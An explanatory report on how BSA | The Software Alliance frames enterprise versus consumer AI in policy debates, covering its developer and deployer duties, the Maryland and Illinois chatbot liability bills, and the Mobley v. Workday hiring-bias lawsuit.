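# How BSA | The Software Alliance separates enterprise AI from consumer AI in policy debates

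## What does BSA mean by enterprise AI, and how does it set it apart from consumer AI?

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) is a trade association that represents the enterprise software industry before governments. It works in more than 20 markets across the United States, Europe and Asia, and its members sell mostly to other businesses. In a submission to an Australian parliamentary committee, BSA (2024) listed their typical products: cloud storage, customer-relationship and human-resources software, identity management, security and collaboration tools. By March 2026 BSA had 44 members, including Microsoft, Oracle, IBM, Salesforce, SAP, Workday and OpenAI. Some members, including OpenAI, also sell to the public.

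In debates over AI law, BSA presents its members' AI as tools for business, distinct from the AI that companies offer directly to the public. It usually illustrates this distinction with examples and very rarely defines it.

BSA has changed its name twice, for reasons that bear on this distinction. It began as the Business Software Alliance and dropped "Business" in October 2012, becoming BSA | The Software Alliance. VCCI News' *Business Software Alliance Unveils New Brand* (2012) quotes Robert Holleyman, then BSA's president, as explaining that the benefits of software now "extend into every aspect of modern life". In January 2025 the association took the old name back. Victoria Espinel, its chief executive since 2013, said in the announcement (BSA, 2025) that the name "helps to clarify our work" for the enterprise software industry. Most of the documents in which BSA developed its message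 on AI date from between the two changes.

### The terms

Enterprise AI, which people in the industry also call business-to-business (B2B) AI, is AI that a company builds for organisations and sells to them for use in their work. Consumer AI is AI that a company offers directly to the public, such as a general chatbot. These working definitions do not come from BSA.

BSA does define two other terms, "developer" and "deployer", and its legislative proposals rely heavily on them. In *The Need for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Espinel (2023) described developers as "the companies that design, code, or produce an AI system" and deployers as the companies that use one. Her example of a developer was a software company that builds a speech-recognition system, and her example of a deployer was a bank that uses AI to make loan decisions. If the bank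 bought its lending software from a vendor, it is using enterprise AI to make decisions that can change a person's life, so even in BSA's own examples "enterprise" cannot simply mean "low-risk".

### Routine and low-risk, 2021 to 2023

Aaron Cooper, BSA's vice president for global policy, gave an early version of the message at a House task force hearing titled "Beyond I, Robot" on 13 October 2021. In the written testimony he filed with the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, he wrote, "Artificial intelligence is not just about robots, self-driving vehicles, or social media." He added that businesses of all sizes could use it to compete better and to make decisions with more data.

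Cooper cited General Motors, which had worked with Autodesk, a BSA member that makes design software, on the bracket that fastens seats and seatbelts to a car's floor. The software produced a design 40 percent lighter and 20 percent stronger than the old one. He also cited Splunk, another member, which sold banks software that spots unusual transactions. He said the sector loses more than $40 billion a year to fraud. As an example of an "inherently low-risk" system, Cooper described one that predicts which fonts a document uses, and the same example appears in later BSA papers.

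Cooper contrasted business AI with AI as the public imagines it. Social media is a consumer product, but robots and driverless cars aren't necessarily, so he was not yet distinguishing business AI from consumer AI. He also didn't present business AI as harmless. Much of the testimony concerned bias, such as that of a widely used hospital algorithm that gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients.

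On 1 August 2023 BSA published a pair of short papers that seem at first sight to draw the line: BSA's *Everyday AI for Consumers* (2023) and a companion, *Everyday AI for Businesses*. BSA reprinted both in full for the Australian committee in 2024. The business examples are the unglamorous work of a large company:

- software that forecasts demand and moves stock between shops before the shelves empty
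- systems that read handwritten documents, or recognise a contract by its format
- automatic replies to people who email to ask whether an invoice has been paid
- tools that transcribe a meeting and pick out the follow-up tasks

Another page, headed "Helping Consumers Behind the Scenes", covers fraud detection and cybersecurity. The public benefits from these without seeing them.

The consumer examples are just as modest. An email program detects when the sender has forgotten an attachment. A video-call service suppresses the noise of a crowded room, or detects a person's outline to fit a virtual background around it. A web form fills in a shipping address. Golf fans get hole-by-hole predictions for a player.

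It is more telling that BSA left ChatGPT and similar products out of the consumer paper. OpenAI had released ChatGPT eight months earlier, so a reader in August 2023 would have expected a paper about consumer AI to cover such products. The only chatbots in the paper are customer-service programs that help shoppers find information such as a store's return policy or locations. Everything else is a feature inside a product that people use for some other purpose. These examples are consumer AI only in the sense that consumers come across them.

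The customer-service chatbot appears in both papers. *Everyday AI for Businesses* describes how it helps the company provide round-the-clock support, even when its staff are off duty. *Everyday AI for Consumers* describes how it saves the customer from scrolling through a long list of frequently asked questions. Both describe the same kind of software, sold to the same kind of buyer. Despite their titles, the papers sort AI by who benefits from it rather than dividing the market into business and consumer products, so one system can fit in both.

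The examples are also drawn from the lower-risk uses of business software. Neither paper mentions software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers or sets insurance terms, although BSA treats such uses as high-risk in its legislative proposals. BSA wrote in the business paper that companies use AI in low-risk ways "in many cases", and in the consumer paper that "many of these uses" present few risks. It did not claim that all enterprise AI is low-risk.

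Six weeks later, on 12 September 2023, Espinel repeated these examples to the Senate and called them enterprise AI. She said consumers and businesses already rely on "a wide range of services powered by enterprise AI". Her consumer examples were reminders about forgotten attachments, self-completing forms, virtual assistants, savings apps and sports predictions. Her business examples were retailers keeping shelves stocked, warehouses planning around supply shortages, and manufacturers detecting hazards on factory floors. In Espinel's usage, the term includes things that ordinary people use every day, so long as an enterprise software company supplies the underlying technology.

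An annex to the testimony, with examples from BSA's members, stretches the term further. Walgreens uses a Databricks platform to forecast demand and redistribute medicines across nearly 9,000 pharmacies, and patients never deal with it. The drug company Eli Lilly has an app that runs on Salesforce's AI and that patients use themselves. The example furthest from business use is Microsoft's Seeing AI, a phone app that describes objects, people and text aloud to blind users. Microsoft provides it to them without a business customer in between, so it is consumer AI by the working definition above. The simplest reading is that BSA included it to show off what its members make and had no strict category in mind.

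### "Not all companies are consumer facing"

BSA stated the contrast most plainly at a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on privacy on 30 July 2025. In her testimony, *Protecting the Virtual You*, BSA managing director Goodloe (2025) said: "Not all companies are consumer facing." She gave the example of an online clothing shop, which may rely on one technology provider to manage customer-service inquiries, another to print shipping labels and track deliveries, and a third for cybersecurity. The customer knows only the shop, though the customer's personal data may pass through all four companies.

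Goodloe said each of the three providers should have to handle the data responsibly, but "they must take different actions to protect consumers". She asked for the law to distinguish controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, from processors, which handle the data on a controller's instructions. Privacy law has made this distinction for decades. It depends on what a company does with a particular set of data, so a business-to-business company is a controller when it collects data for its own purposes.

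The clothing store example shows better than any of the AI papers why BSA thinks the difference matters. A company that has no direct contact with consumers would struggle to ask for their consent or give them notice. But Goodloe was describing companies and their data, so the passage is evidence of how BSA thinks about business-to-business suppliers in general, and quoting it as BSA's definition of enterprise AI would be a stretch.

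### National competitiveness, 2025 and 2026

Nine days before Goodloe testified, BSA had begun a different line of argument with its *US Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda* (2025), dated 21 July, which used "enterprise AI" in its title and asked the government to help spread it. The recommendations cover talent and workforce, infrastructure and data, and governance frameworks. In August, BSA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compared the agenda with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and found that both shared the priorities "essential to win the global AI race".

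BSA then published further editions, including the *Global Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda* (2026) in February, the *US States Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda* (2026) in March and the *Enterprise AI Adoption Agenda in the EU* (2026) in April. Its *AI Global Adoption* page collects others for Japan, India and Southeast Asia. The wording barely changes between editions. In the global edition, BSA wrote that winning with AI "is not only about creating the most powerful tools" but also about getting the best tools into use across the economy. It also said that the places that promote secure adoption most effectively will gain most. BSA promises "substantial economic gains" in the global edition and "substantial competitiveness gains" in the European one, which fits current priorities in Brussels.

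BSA's agendas again change what enterprise AI is contrasted with. In 2021 it was robots and social media, and in 2023 it was whatever AI was getting attention. The agendas contrast it with the race to build the most powerful model, which BSA treats as only part of the contest, and they hardly mention consumer AI.

Espinel had already made the economic argument in 2023, when she told the Senate that countries which support broad adoption of AI "will see the greatest growth in jobs and economic prosperity". She used it then to argue for legislation, reasoning that businesses adopt only what they trust and that rules create trust, and she urged Congress to pass rules for high-risk uses without delay. In the agendas, adoption has become the goal, and "workable" governance frameworks are one way to reach it. This is more a shift of emphasis than a reversal, since BSA still supported rules for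 high-risk uses in 2026, but the agendas show little of Espinel's earlier urgency about passing a law.

BSA's members sell AI products, so they stand to gain from wider adoption. Brody (2025), in *BSA Releases AI Adoption Agenda*, reported for Punchbowl News that the group is worried by figures showing that only about 30 percent of American workers use products like the ones its members sell, "so it's urging the government to help". BSA therefore has a commercial interest in its forecasts about who will benefit from adoption, though this does not make its economic case wrong. BSA was still making an economic case in December 2026. Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported for Nextgov that BSA argued that models whose trained parameters anyone can download bring lower costs and other benefits across industry sectors.

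### The explicit contrast is Salesforce's

A point-by-point comparison of enterprise and consumer AI comes from a member company rather than from BSA itself. *Enterprise AI Needs a Nuanced Policy Approach*, a white paper Salesforce released in May 2024, summarises the differences the company sees. Salesforce sells customer-management software and appears in BSA's membership lists from 2021 to 2026.

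| | Enterprise AI, according to Salesforce | Consumer AI, according to Salesforce |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | Specifically for business settings | Open-ended and available to anyone |
| Context | Often specialised inputs and outputs, to suit a business need | Broader uses, hence more prone to misuse and harmful effects |
| Data | Typically curated data, obtained from customers with their consent, in more controlled settings | Data from a broad range of sources |
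| Privacy, security and accuracy | Companies often have an incentive to add safeguards, to protect their reputation and competitive edge | No obligation to meet "these requirements" |
| Contracts | Customer contracts and procurement rules bind the seller, often with regular reviews | Companies tell users what data they will collect; users cannot negotiate |

The argument about contracts is the strongest of these. A corporation that buys software for thousands of employees can insist on terms that a person who clicks "I agree" can't get. Those terms protect the buyer, though, who is not always the person the software affects. The comparison of safeguards is weaker. Salesforce describes an incentive on the enterprise side but faults consumer applications for lacking a requirement, and makers of consumer apps also have reputations to protect. On data, Salesforce claims that the enterprise approach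 limits hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). That is plausible for a narrow tool working from a company's own records, but the summary contains no measurements to support it.

All of this text comes from Salesforce. BSA does not appear to have adopted it or to have published its own definition distinguishing enterprise AI from consumer AI. Espinel used the term "enterprise AI" in 2023 for services on both sides of the supposed line, and BSA's summaries of the adoption agendas use it without defining it.

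BSA's *Significant Concerns with Liability Regime in SB 827* (2026), a letter of 10 March 2026 to a Maryland senate committee about a chatbot bill, offered "the enterprise software sector's perspective" and objected that the bill would cover nearly all generative AI systems regardless of context. The letter repeated BSA's usual examples, including digital files, self-completing forms and supply-chain forecasts. It asked the senators to concentrate on AI that decides who gets things like housing, healthcare or a job, and to give developers and deployers different obligations. It did not ask them to exempt chatbots that companies sell to other companies, which would have written the distinction between enterprise and consumer AI into law.

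## Who would carry which legal duties under BSA's approach?

BSA asks lawmakers to determine whether a particular use of AI is high-risk, and what part each company plays in supplying or using the system, before they impose a duty. It does not ask for separate rules for business and consumer AI. Its business-to-business message is relevant to each company's role, because a company that sells software to other companies often can't see what they do with it.

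### Which uses count as high-risk

In her September 2023 Senate testimony, Espinel defined high-risk systems as those that determine a person's eligibility for housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare, insurance or access to physical places of public accommodation, such as hotels and restaurants. She urged Congress to require companies that develop or use AI in these ways to:

- establish risk management programmes
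- carry out annual impact assessments of high-risk uses
- certify publicly that they have met these requirements

Espinel described a risk management programme as a set of internal policies, staff with defined responsibilities, and a repeatable process for finding and reducing risks. An impact assessment identifies a system's risks, estimates how much harm the system could do, and records the steps taken to prevent that harm. The company carries out the assessment itself. Espinel did not propose that it publish the results, so the public would see only the certification.

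The list reflects BSA's concern about bias. Espinel asked for rules to address "the potential for bias when AI systems are used in high-risk ways", and the list covers decisions in which discrimination does serious damage. It does not cover a chatbot that gives someone dangerous advice, because the chatbot isn't deciding whether that person is eligible for anything.

BSA has since adjusted both the list and the duties. In a July letter to the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, BSA (2026) mentioned operating critical infrastructure, alongside eligibility decisions, as a use that raises more concern than uses such as budget forecasting. In *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*, Pensyl (2026), a policy director at BSA, told an Illinois Senate subcommittee in April that BSA still supported mandatory risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk uses. Pensyl did not mention annual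 assessments or public certification. This doesn't prove that BSA has dropped them, but it was asking for less than Espinel had.

Pensyl also argued against audits by outside firms. She said that no professional body certifies AI auditors and that an audit may expose trade secrets or personal data. These problems are real, but without outside audits each company would be left to assess its own system. In the July letter, BSA also opposed routine reporting to regulators. BSA would let regulators request documents where a potential violation exists, so a regulator would need some reason for suspicion before seeing the assessment.

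### Why BSA would divide the duties

BSA argues for dividing the duties between developers and deployers according to what each knows and controls. *AI Developers and Deployers*, a short BSA paper from March 2023, explains that the developer can describe the training data but generally doesn't know how a customer uses the system. The deployer knows whether it is using the system as intended, what human oversight there is, what the system produces and what people complain about. If a law required the software company to supervise a bank's lending, or the bank to describe training data it had never seen, neither could do the job properly, and the borrower would be no safer.

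Espinel's examples of how bias arises support placing duties on both the developer and the deployer. The hospital algorithm underrated the needs of Black patients because it used past healthcare spending to predict future need, and less had been spent on Black patients because they historically had less access to care. That mistake was in the design. But a system can also pass every test before sale and go wrong later, because the world changes or because the deployer uses it on a population unlike the one in the training data. The deployer is better placed to notice those problems.

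BSA's argument is weaker on what developers can know. Developers' ignorance of how their software is later used is partly a result of their contracts, though BSA treats it as a fact about the market. A developer could require customers to report problems, and one that runs its software as a cloud service may be able to monitor for some problems itself. The law could reasonably require developers to find out more than they do now.

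### The model in privacy law

BSA most often cites the split between controllers and processors as a precedent. Goodloe told senators in 2025 that all 20 comprehensive state privacy laws make this distinction, although California uses the terms "business" and "service provider". Her example was a grocery store that collects customer information and keeps it with a cloud storage company.

The store is the controller. Under many of the state laws, it must tell customers how and why it uses their data, obtain consent before processing sensitive data, and limit what it collects. It must also respond to customers' requests to see, correct or delete their data, and assess the effects of certain activities. The cloud company is the processor. It must follow its contract with the store, keep the data confidential, and delete or return it when the service ends. It must also hold its subcontractors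 to the same obligations and give the store the information it needs for its assessments. Both companies must have reasonable security. If the cloud company breaks the agreement and uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller and takes on a controller's duties.

Legislators can write role-based duties that work across many industries, but the comparison between data processors and AI developers is imperfect. A processor that stores a shop's records makes few choices that affect the shop's customers, whereas the developer of lending software decides what the system learns from and what it predicts. BSA's AI proposal accounts for this difference. It would have the developer assess its own system, while a processor mainly helps with the controller's assessment.

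BSA also resists some rules that would give controllers more power over their suppliers. Pensyl objected to two Illinois privacy bills, SB 2875 and SB 3890, partly because they would let a controller object before its processor hired a subcontractor. She said this would delay vendors that need to respond quickly to security threats. That may be true, but without the right to object, the controller would be answerable to consumers for a supply chain it has limited power to change.

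### A bank buys lending software

In the March 2023 paper BSA gave the example of a software company that designs a system to help a bank sort loan applications. Suppose the bank relies on the results to approve or refuse loans. Credit is on Espinel's list, so the use is high-risk and both companies have duties. BSA would have them document the following, "as appropriate":

| | Software company (developer) | Bank (deployer) |
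|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is intended to do | What the bank intends to use it for |
| Risks | Known, likely and specific high risks, and the steps taken to reduce them | The same |
| Design | Known limitations and an overview of the training data | No entry |
| Testing | How the company evaluated the system before sale | How the system is evaluated, if applicable |
| People affected | No entry | Transparency measures, including notices to them |
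| After the sale | No entry | Monitoring and safeguards for users, if applicable |

The software company does most of this work before the sale and has no dealings with the applicant. The bank tells the applicant that it uses AI, decides whether to lend, hears any complaint and checks that its lending is fair. Under the 2023 proposal, each company would repeat its assessment every year and certify publicly that it had complied. A bank that built the system itself would have the duties of both developer and deployer.

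Now suppose the bank turns down a creditworthy applicant because of a flaw in the training data. The applicant can complain to the bank. Under the kind of state AI law that BSA was asking for in 2026, only the attorney general could sue either company for neglecting its duties, though the applicant might have rights under other laws. The attorney general would have to establish which company was at fault, and the two sets of documents should help. If both companies had met their duties and still missed the flaw, neither would have broken that law.

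The same software company might also sell the bank a tool that fills in standard forms for an employee to check. Espinel listed this kind of form-filling among everyday uses that present few risks, so it would not need an impact assessment, even though the buyer and seller are the same. A lender that offered loans only through its own consumer app would have the same duties as the bank, because the risk test does not depend on whether software is sold to a business or offered to the public.

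### Two chatbot bills and the question of liability

In 2026, legislators in Maryland and Illinois instead proposed treating chatbots as products and making companies strictly liable for the harm their chatbots cause.

The Maryland General Assembly's *Consumer Protection and Product Liability* (2026), or SB 827, defined a chatbot as a generative AI system with a "natural language interface" that adapts its responses to what a user enters. Its main provisions would have:

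- required a permanent on-screen warning that the chatbot is not human, and a pop-up warning at the start of a conversation and after every hour of continuous use
- required a user's consent before a company trained the chatbot on what the user typed
- required monthly safety testing, with the findings published
- allowed courts to hold a developer or operator strictly liable for injury to a user
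- allowed individuals to sue, with punitive damages of up to three times their actual losses for knowing violations

BSA's March letter to the Maryland senators, which Pensyl signed, was right that the bill ignored the context in which people use a chatbot. An assistant that answers employees' questions about their company's contracts has a natural language interface and adapts its answers, so under the bill it would count as a chatbot and the employees as its users. They would get the same hourly warnings as a teenager talking to a companion app.

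BSA also complained that the bill failed to distinguish developers from deployers, which is only partly fair. SB 827 defined a developer, who designs and creates a chatbot, separately from an operator, who makes it available. The developer would have established the warnings and the operator would have displayed them. But the definition of operator could include the developer, and either could face strict liability, so the distinction mattered least for liability, where the most money was at stake.

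The Illinois General Assembly's *Chatbot Provider Liability Act* (2026), or HB 5044, did not distinguish between roles. Anyone who created, distributed or otherwise made available a chatbot would be liable for injuries it caused to a user, even if they had taken "all reasonable care", had not supplied the chatbot directly or had no contract with the user. This is serious for a business software company, because its lack of a direct relationship with the public is a large part of its case for lighter duties.

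BSA sent a letter on HB 5044 on 1 May 2026. Pensyl had already made BSA's general case on liability in her April testimony to the Illinois Senate subcommittee, in much the same words as the Maryland letter. She argued that strict liability depends on outcomes, when liability should depend on conduct. In her view, a developer would be held liable for a customer's decision if the customer created serious risks by using a system for a purpose other than the one it was suited to.

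BSA would instead give each company clear obligations and hold it liable for failing to meet them. It also spoke favorably of a duty of care, under which a court asks whether a company took reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm, given its role, expertise and resources. BSA particularly likes the idea of pairing that duty with a list of actions that would satisfy it. If a company has been careful and someone is hurt anyway, a duty of care leaves the loss with the injured person, while strict liability would shift it to the company.

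Pensyl's argument is persuasive when one company builds a system and another decides how to use it, but much less so when a single company does both, as when a developer offers its own chatbot to the public. Users still make choices, but no business customer's decisions could explain the harm. BSA nevertheless asked the Maryland senators to remove strict liability altogether, including for such companies.

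BSA's alternative for Maryland, which focused on eligibility decisions, would also have left out most of what worried the bills' supporters. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, or EPIC (2026), told the Maryland committee that harms from chatbots were rising rapidly. A deputy attorney general said at the Illinois House hearing that her office had reviewed cases of harm from false information given by chatbots, according to The Center Square's *Illinois AI regulations have mild industry support, could draw federal ire* (2026). A duty of care could cover such cases, which fall outside BSA's list of eligibility decisions.

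BSA says only the attorney general should enforce an AI law. It argues that one enforcer can issue clear guidance, while private lawsuits may lead courts to interpret the same duty in conflicting ways. State privacy laws offer some support for this position. Goodloe pointed out that none of the 20 lets consumers sue over privacy violations, though California allows suits over certain data breaches. But SB 827 would also have told the attorney general's consumer protection division to write regulations, so Maryland could have had both official guidance and private lawsuits. And in Illinois, the attorney general's office, which BSA would trust with all enforcement, supported a bill that let users sue.

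Neither bill had become law as of its latest records. The Maryland General Assembly's history of SB 827 lists no action after a committee hearing on 12 March. The Maryland Association of Counties (MACo) confirmed in its *2026 End of Session Wrap-Up* (2026) that the bill and its House counterpart, HB 1250, did not pass. The counties shared BSA's concern about context. They argued in MACo's *AI Chatbot Regulations Pause, Setting Stage for Future Policy Discussions* (2026) that their chatbots were limited, curated tools, unlike most private ones, and they had sought an exemption for local government. The bill history gives no reason for the committee's inaction, so it is unclear how much BSA's letter mattered.

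The Illinois House sent HB 5044 back to its Rules Committee on 27 March, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *HB5044* (2026). PRIA's bill-tracking page, *CHATBOT PROVIDER-LIABILITY* (2026), lists no later action. Legislators still heard testimony on the bill in early May, when EPIC, whose model bill was the basis for HB 5044, urged them to advance it.

BSA also opposes broader liability for AI systems other than chatbots. In January 2025, it joined other industry groups in calling on the European Union to withdraw its proposed AI Liability Directive, citing legal uncertainty and Europe's competitiveness.

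### Integrators, frontier models and federal law

By 2026 BSA had added a third role, the integrator. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, published in June, describes integrators as companies that put another company's AI model into their own software. For example, a video-call company might add a model to summarise meetings. Some integrators connect the model to their product without changing it, while others modify it first. They know what they changed, but usually not how the original developer trained the model or how customers use the result.

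The integrator role describes much of what business software companies now do, so including it makes BSA's account of the industry more accurate. It also divides knowledge of a system among more companies. If the lending software in the earlier example ran on a third company's model, each of the three companies would understand only part of the system. BSA proposes that they share information. In a post on the EU's rules for general-purpose models, BSA (2025) said that integrators that make only limited changes should tell the next company about those changes, leaving out sensitive details. The 2026 paper explains what each company is likely to know but, unlike the 2023 paper, does not list what each must document.

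BSA has also accepted some duties that don't depend on an eligibility decision. In the July letter, it supported requiring developers of generative AI applications to attach machine-readable origin information to AI-made images, audio and video. It opposed visible labels, which it said people can easily remove or fake.

BSA said safety rules may be appropriate for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, where there are "material national security risks". It meant expert-level help in creating chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, or advanced cyberattacks. It wanted the rules to cover only models that exceed a high threshold of computing power and also prove dangerous in a capability evaluation. It also wanted any duty to report incidents to be narrow, covering events such as the theft of a model's weights (its trained parameters), with companies reporting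 to a single national body. BSA's openness to rules for frontier models is an exception to its usual advice, repeated in the Maryland letter, to regulate uses of AI and avoid broad rules for a type of technology.

BSA wants Congress to write these rules and override state law. In January, BSA's *Preemption With Precision* (2026) proposed a limited version of this, in which a national approach set by Congress on a specific AI issue would override state laws on that issue. Craig Albright, who leads BSA's US lobbying, gave frontier-model safety as the example and wrote that states could continue their work on consumer protection, fraud and workplace protections. On that principle, a federal law on frontier models would have left Maryland free to pass its chatbot bill.

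The July letter went further by asking for a national framework that covers "both AI development and use", though BSA still asked Congress to preempt only "corresponding" state requirements. Many state rules could correspond to a law that broad, including rules on chatbots and on decisions about credit or jobs. The states' remaining authority would depend on how Congress defined "corresponding".

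## Does the line hold when business software affects the public?

BSA's division of duties assumes that a software company supplies a tool and its customer decides what happens to people. A lawsuit against Workday, a BSA member that sells human-resources software, has tested that assumption in California federal court since February 2023.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley is a Black man over forty who has a finance degree, anxiety and depression. From 2017 he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to handle applications, and he says none of his applications succeeded. He usually found the job on a site such as LinkedIn, followed a link to the employer's Workday page, and created an account there. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that he says required the same qualifications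 as the contract work he was already doing there.

Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. He claimed both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, in which a practice disadvantages a protected group more than others, whether or not anyone intended it to. He also claimed under California law that Workday had aided discrimination by its customers.

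Workday answered that federal discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on this in July 2024, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). She agreed that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not shown that it finds candidates for employers. But the statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a company can be liable as an agent if employers have handed it a function they traditionally perform themselves, and that rejecting applicants is such a function, even when software does it.

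Lin illustrated the limit of this liability with the example of a spreadsheet. If an employer sorts workers by birthdate and discards everyone over forty, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Workday's tools, by contrast, recommended some candidates and rejected others, according to Mobley.

Lin had also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges to employers who have no idea it does so. The lawyer acknowledged that nobody could sue an employer for intentional discrimination unless the employer knew what was happening. Lin concluded that, without agency liability, it seemed nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

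Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination because he had not alleged facts suggesting that Workday meant to discriminate. She also dismissed the California claim, with permission to amend it, and let the disparate-impact claims go ahead. The ruling settled, for this court, that a software seller can be an employer's agent. Because a judge at that stage assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, the ruling left open whether Workday's tools had discriminated against anyone.

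### Workday's defence and the nationwide collective

In a March 2025 brief, Workday compared its recruiting software to Microsoft Word. It said customers all buy the same "off the shelf" product and run it themselves. They can turn features on or off, ignore the AI's output and read every application one at a time. If the software rejects someone automatically, it is applying a condition the customer chose, such as willingness to relocate. Workday said it does not recommend or screen candidates, and that its customers make the hiring decisions.

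The comparison with Word works for the relocation filter but less well for Candidate Skills Match. This Workday feature uses AI to compare the skills in a job posting with those in an application and rates the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". An employer can ignore a "low" rating, but the software, not the employer, produced it.

Lin accepted much the same distinction in May 2025, in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The order allowed people aged 40 and over nationwide to join Mobley's age claim if they had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been "denied employment recommendations". She limited that phrase to applicants whom Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened but not recommended. The employer must also have received that result, unless the software rejected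 the applicant outright. The order excluded people whom an employer had filtered using only its own criteria, because in their case Workday was no different from a spreadsheet.

Preliminary certification has a "low bar", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) put it, and its main effect is to notify potential members of the case. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected through its software in the period, so the notice might reach hundreds of millions of people. Lin answered that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to withhold notice. Applicants had until 7 March 2026 to join, according to KCCR's *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software*.

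On 6 March 2026 Lin also ruled that the federal age-discrimination law lets job applicants, not only employees, bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive (2026) noted that two federal appeals courts elsewhere had held the opposite, so the age claim could still fail on appeal for reasons unrelated to AI. *Workday, AI Hiring Plaintiffs Dispute Need For Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2026) reported that by late April the two sides had finished briefing Lin on whether the question should go to an appeals court immediately.

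Workday also argued that California law did not cover its screening of people outside the state for jobs outside the state. Lin called the argument "odd" because it seemed to expose Workday to the laws of every state and country where its customers hire, according to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*. In June she allowed the California claims to proceed because the relevant conduct could have occurred at Workday's headquarters there, as People of Color in Tech's *California Judge Allows Discrimination Claims To Proceed* (2026) reported. If the plaintiffs are right, some of the conduct that affects applicants in other states takes place at Workday's own offices.

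On 10 November 2026, Workday tried to break up the case with two filings, described in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Workday opposed the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability in one, and in the other asked Lin to undo the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. If Lin granted the second motion, the collective would become individual suits, according to Mills's *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (2026).

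Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". It said that two companies had built the three AI features at issue, using different training data, and that each customer chose whether to use them. For the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, it said, there was no evidence that the AI had scored them. It added that the plaintiffs' expert had not analysed age, because the data contained no ages, and had declined to give an opinion on causation.

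That last point could be a serious problem for the plaintiffs, who have to show that the software caused a disparity. Another of Workday's arguments is weaker than it looks. Workday notes that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But people join a case like this because they have had little success anywhere, so their accounts can't show whether the software lowered older applicants' chances in general. A comparison of all applicants by age would be much better evidence.

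Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated.

### Who controls the outcome of a job application?

An employer that uses Workday decides whether to turn on an AI feature, how much weight to give its results and whom to hire. This control supports BSA's view that a deployer should answer for its own decisions. But the employer doesn't decide how the feature turns a résumé into a score. If the score is biased, an employer that relies on it in good faith carries that bias into its hiring decisions.

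The employer may also be badly placed to notice that a tool is biased, because rejecting one applicant tells it almost nothing about bias. Mobley's allegations are suggestive because they involve more than 100 applications across many industries, and Lin observed that those jobs had Workday in common. A large employer could test its own results by age or race, but only the supplier can compare results across thousands of employers.

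BSA argues that developers generally can't see how customers use their systems. Workday similarly said in its March 2025 brief that it had no access to applicants' data, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California found the limits on its access less absolute. Workday acknowledged that it could see which customers had enabled AI features. It did not dispute that it hosts the applicant data, and it confirmed that it could identify an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score if the customer consented. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data except under a court order. There are good privacy reasons for this restriction, but a law could still require bias testing on data that doesn't identify anyone.

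BSA's best reply is that it has never asked for hiring software to go unregulated. It lists hiring among the high-risk uses for which it proposes duties for both developers and deployers. Workday's argument in court that discrimination law does not apply to a software vendor goes further than anything BSA has proposed.

This is a good answer to the claim that BSA treats all business software as harmless, but it doesn't fully answer Mobley's case. BSA's 2023 paper on developers and deployers made the deployer responsible for monitoring a system after the sale, and a single deployer would struggle to see the pattern Mobley alleges. The duties BSA accepts also differ from the liability Mobley seeks, since a careful developer can still sell a tool with a disparate impact.

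Lin's agency test resembles BSA's role-based approach because both depend on what a company actually does. But under the privacy laws that BSA holds up as a model, a processor takes on a controller's duties when it departs from its customer's instructions, whereas on Mobley's theory, Workday became the employers' agent by doing what they had paid it to do.

### A retailer's chatbot

Customer-service chatbots are harder to classify as enterprise or consumer AI, because the buyer is a business and the user is a member of the public. Suppose a shopper asks a retailer's chatbot whether she can return a coat bought in a sale, and it wrongly says yes. The retailer bought the chatbot from a customer-service software company, which built it on a third company's model.

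BSA's distinction between developers, integrators and deployers helps identify who could have prevented the chatbot's error. The retailer, as deployer, wrote the returns policy, receives the shopper's complaint and can switch the chatbot off. The software company, as integrator, may control how the chatbot looks up the policy and what instructions the model receives with each question. Only the developer can retrain the model to guess less often.

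The shopper can't tell which company caused the mistake, and the retailer may not be able to either. An out-of-date policy page, a faulty search and a model that generated false information could all produce the same wrong answer. BSA would say this is why duties should follow roles, and it is right that holding the model's developer responsible for the retailer's returns policy would be silly. But dividing the duties only works if the companies share records of the chatbot's answers and how it produced them. For the shopper, it would be simplest if the retailer honoured or corrected the answer, then settled the matter with its suppliers under their contracts.

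BSA has accepted one duty that depends on who is using the software rather than who bought it. Its May 2024 submission to the Australian committee recommended that chatbots tell consumers they are dealing with AI. BSA said that, in general, the need to disclose depends on the circumstances, but it plainly thinks that members of the public may need their own protection when they talk to business software.

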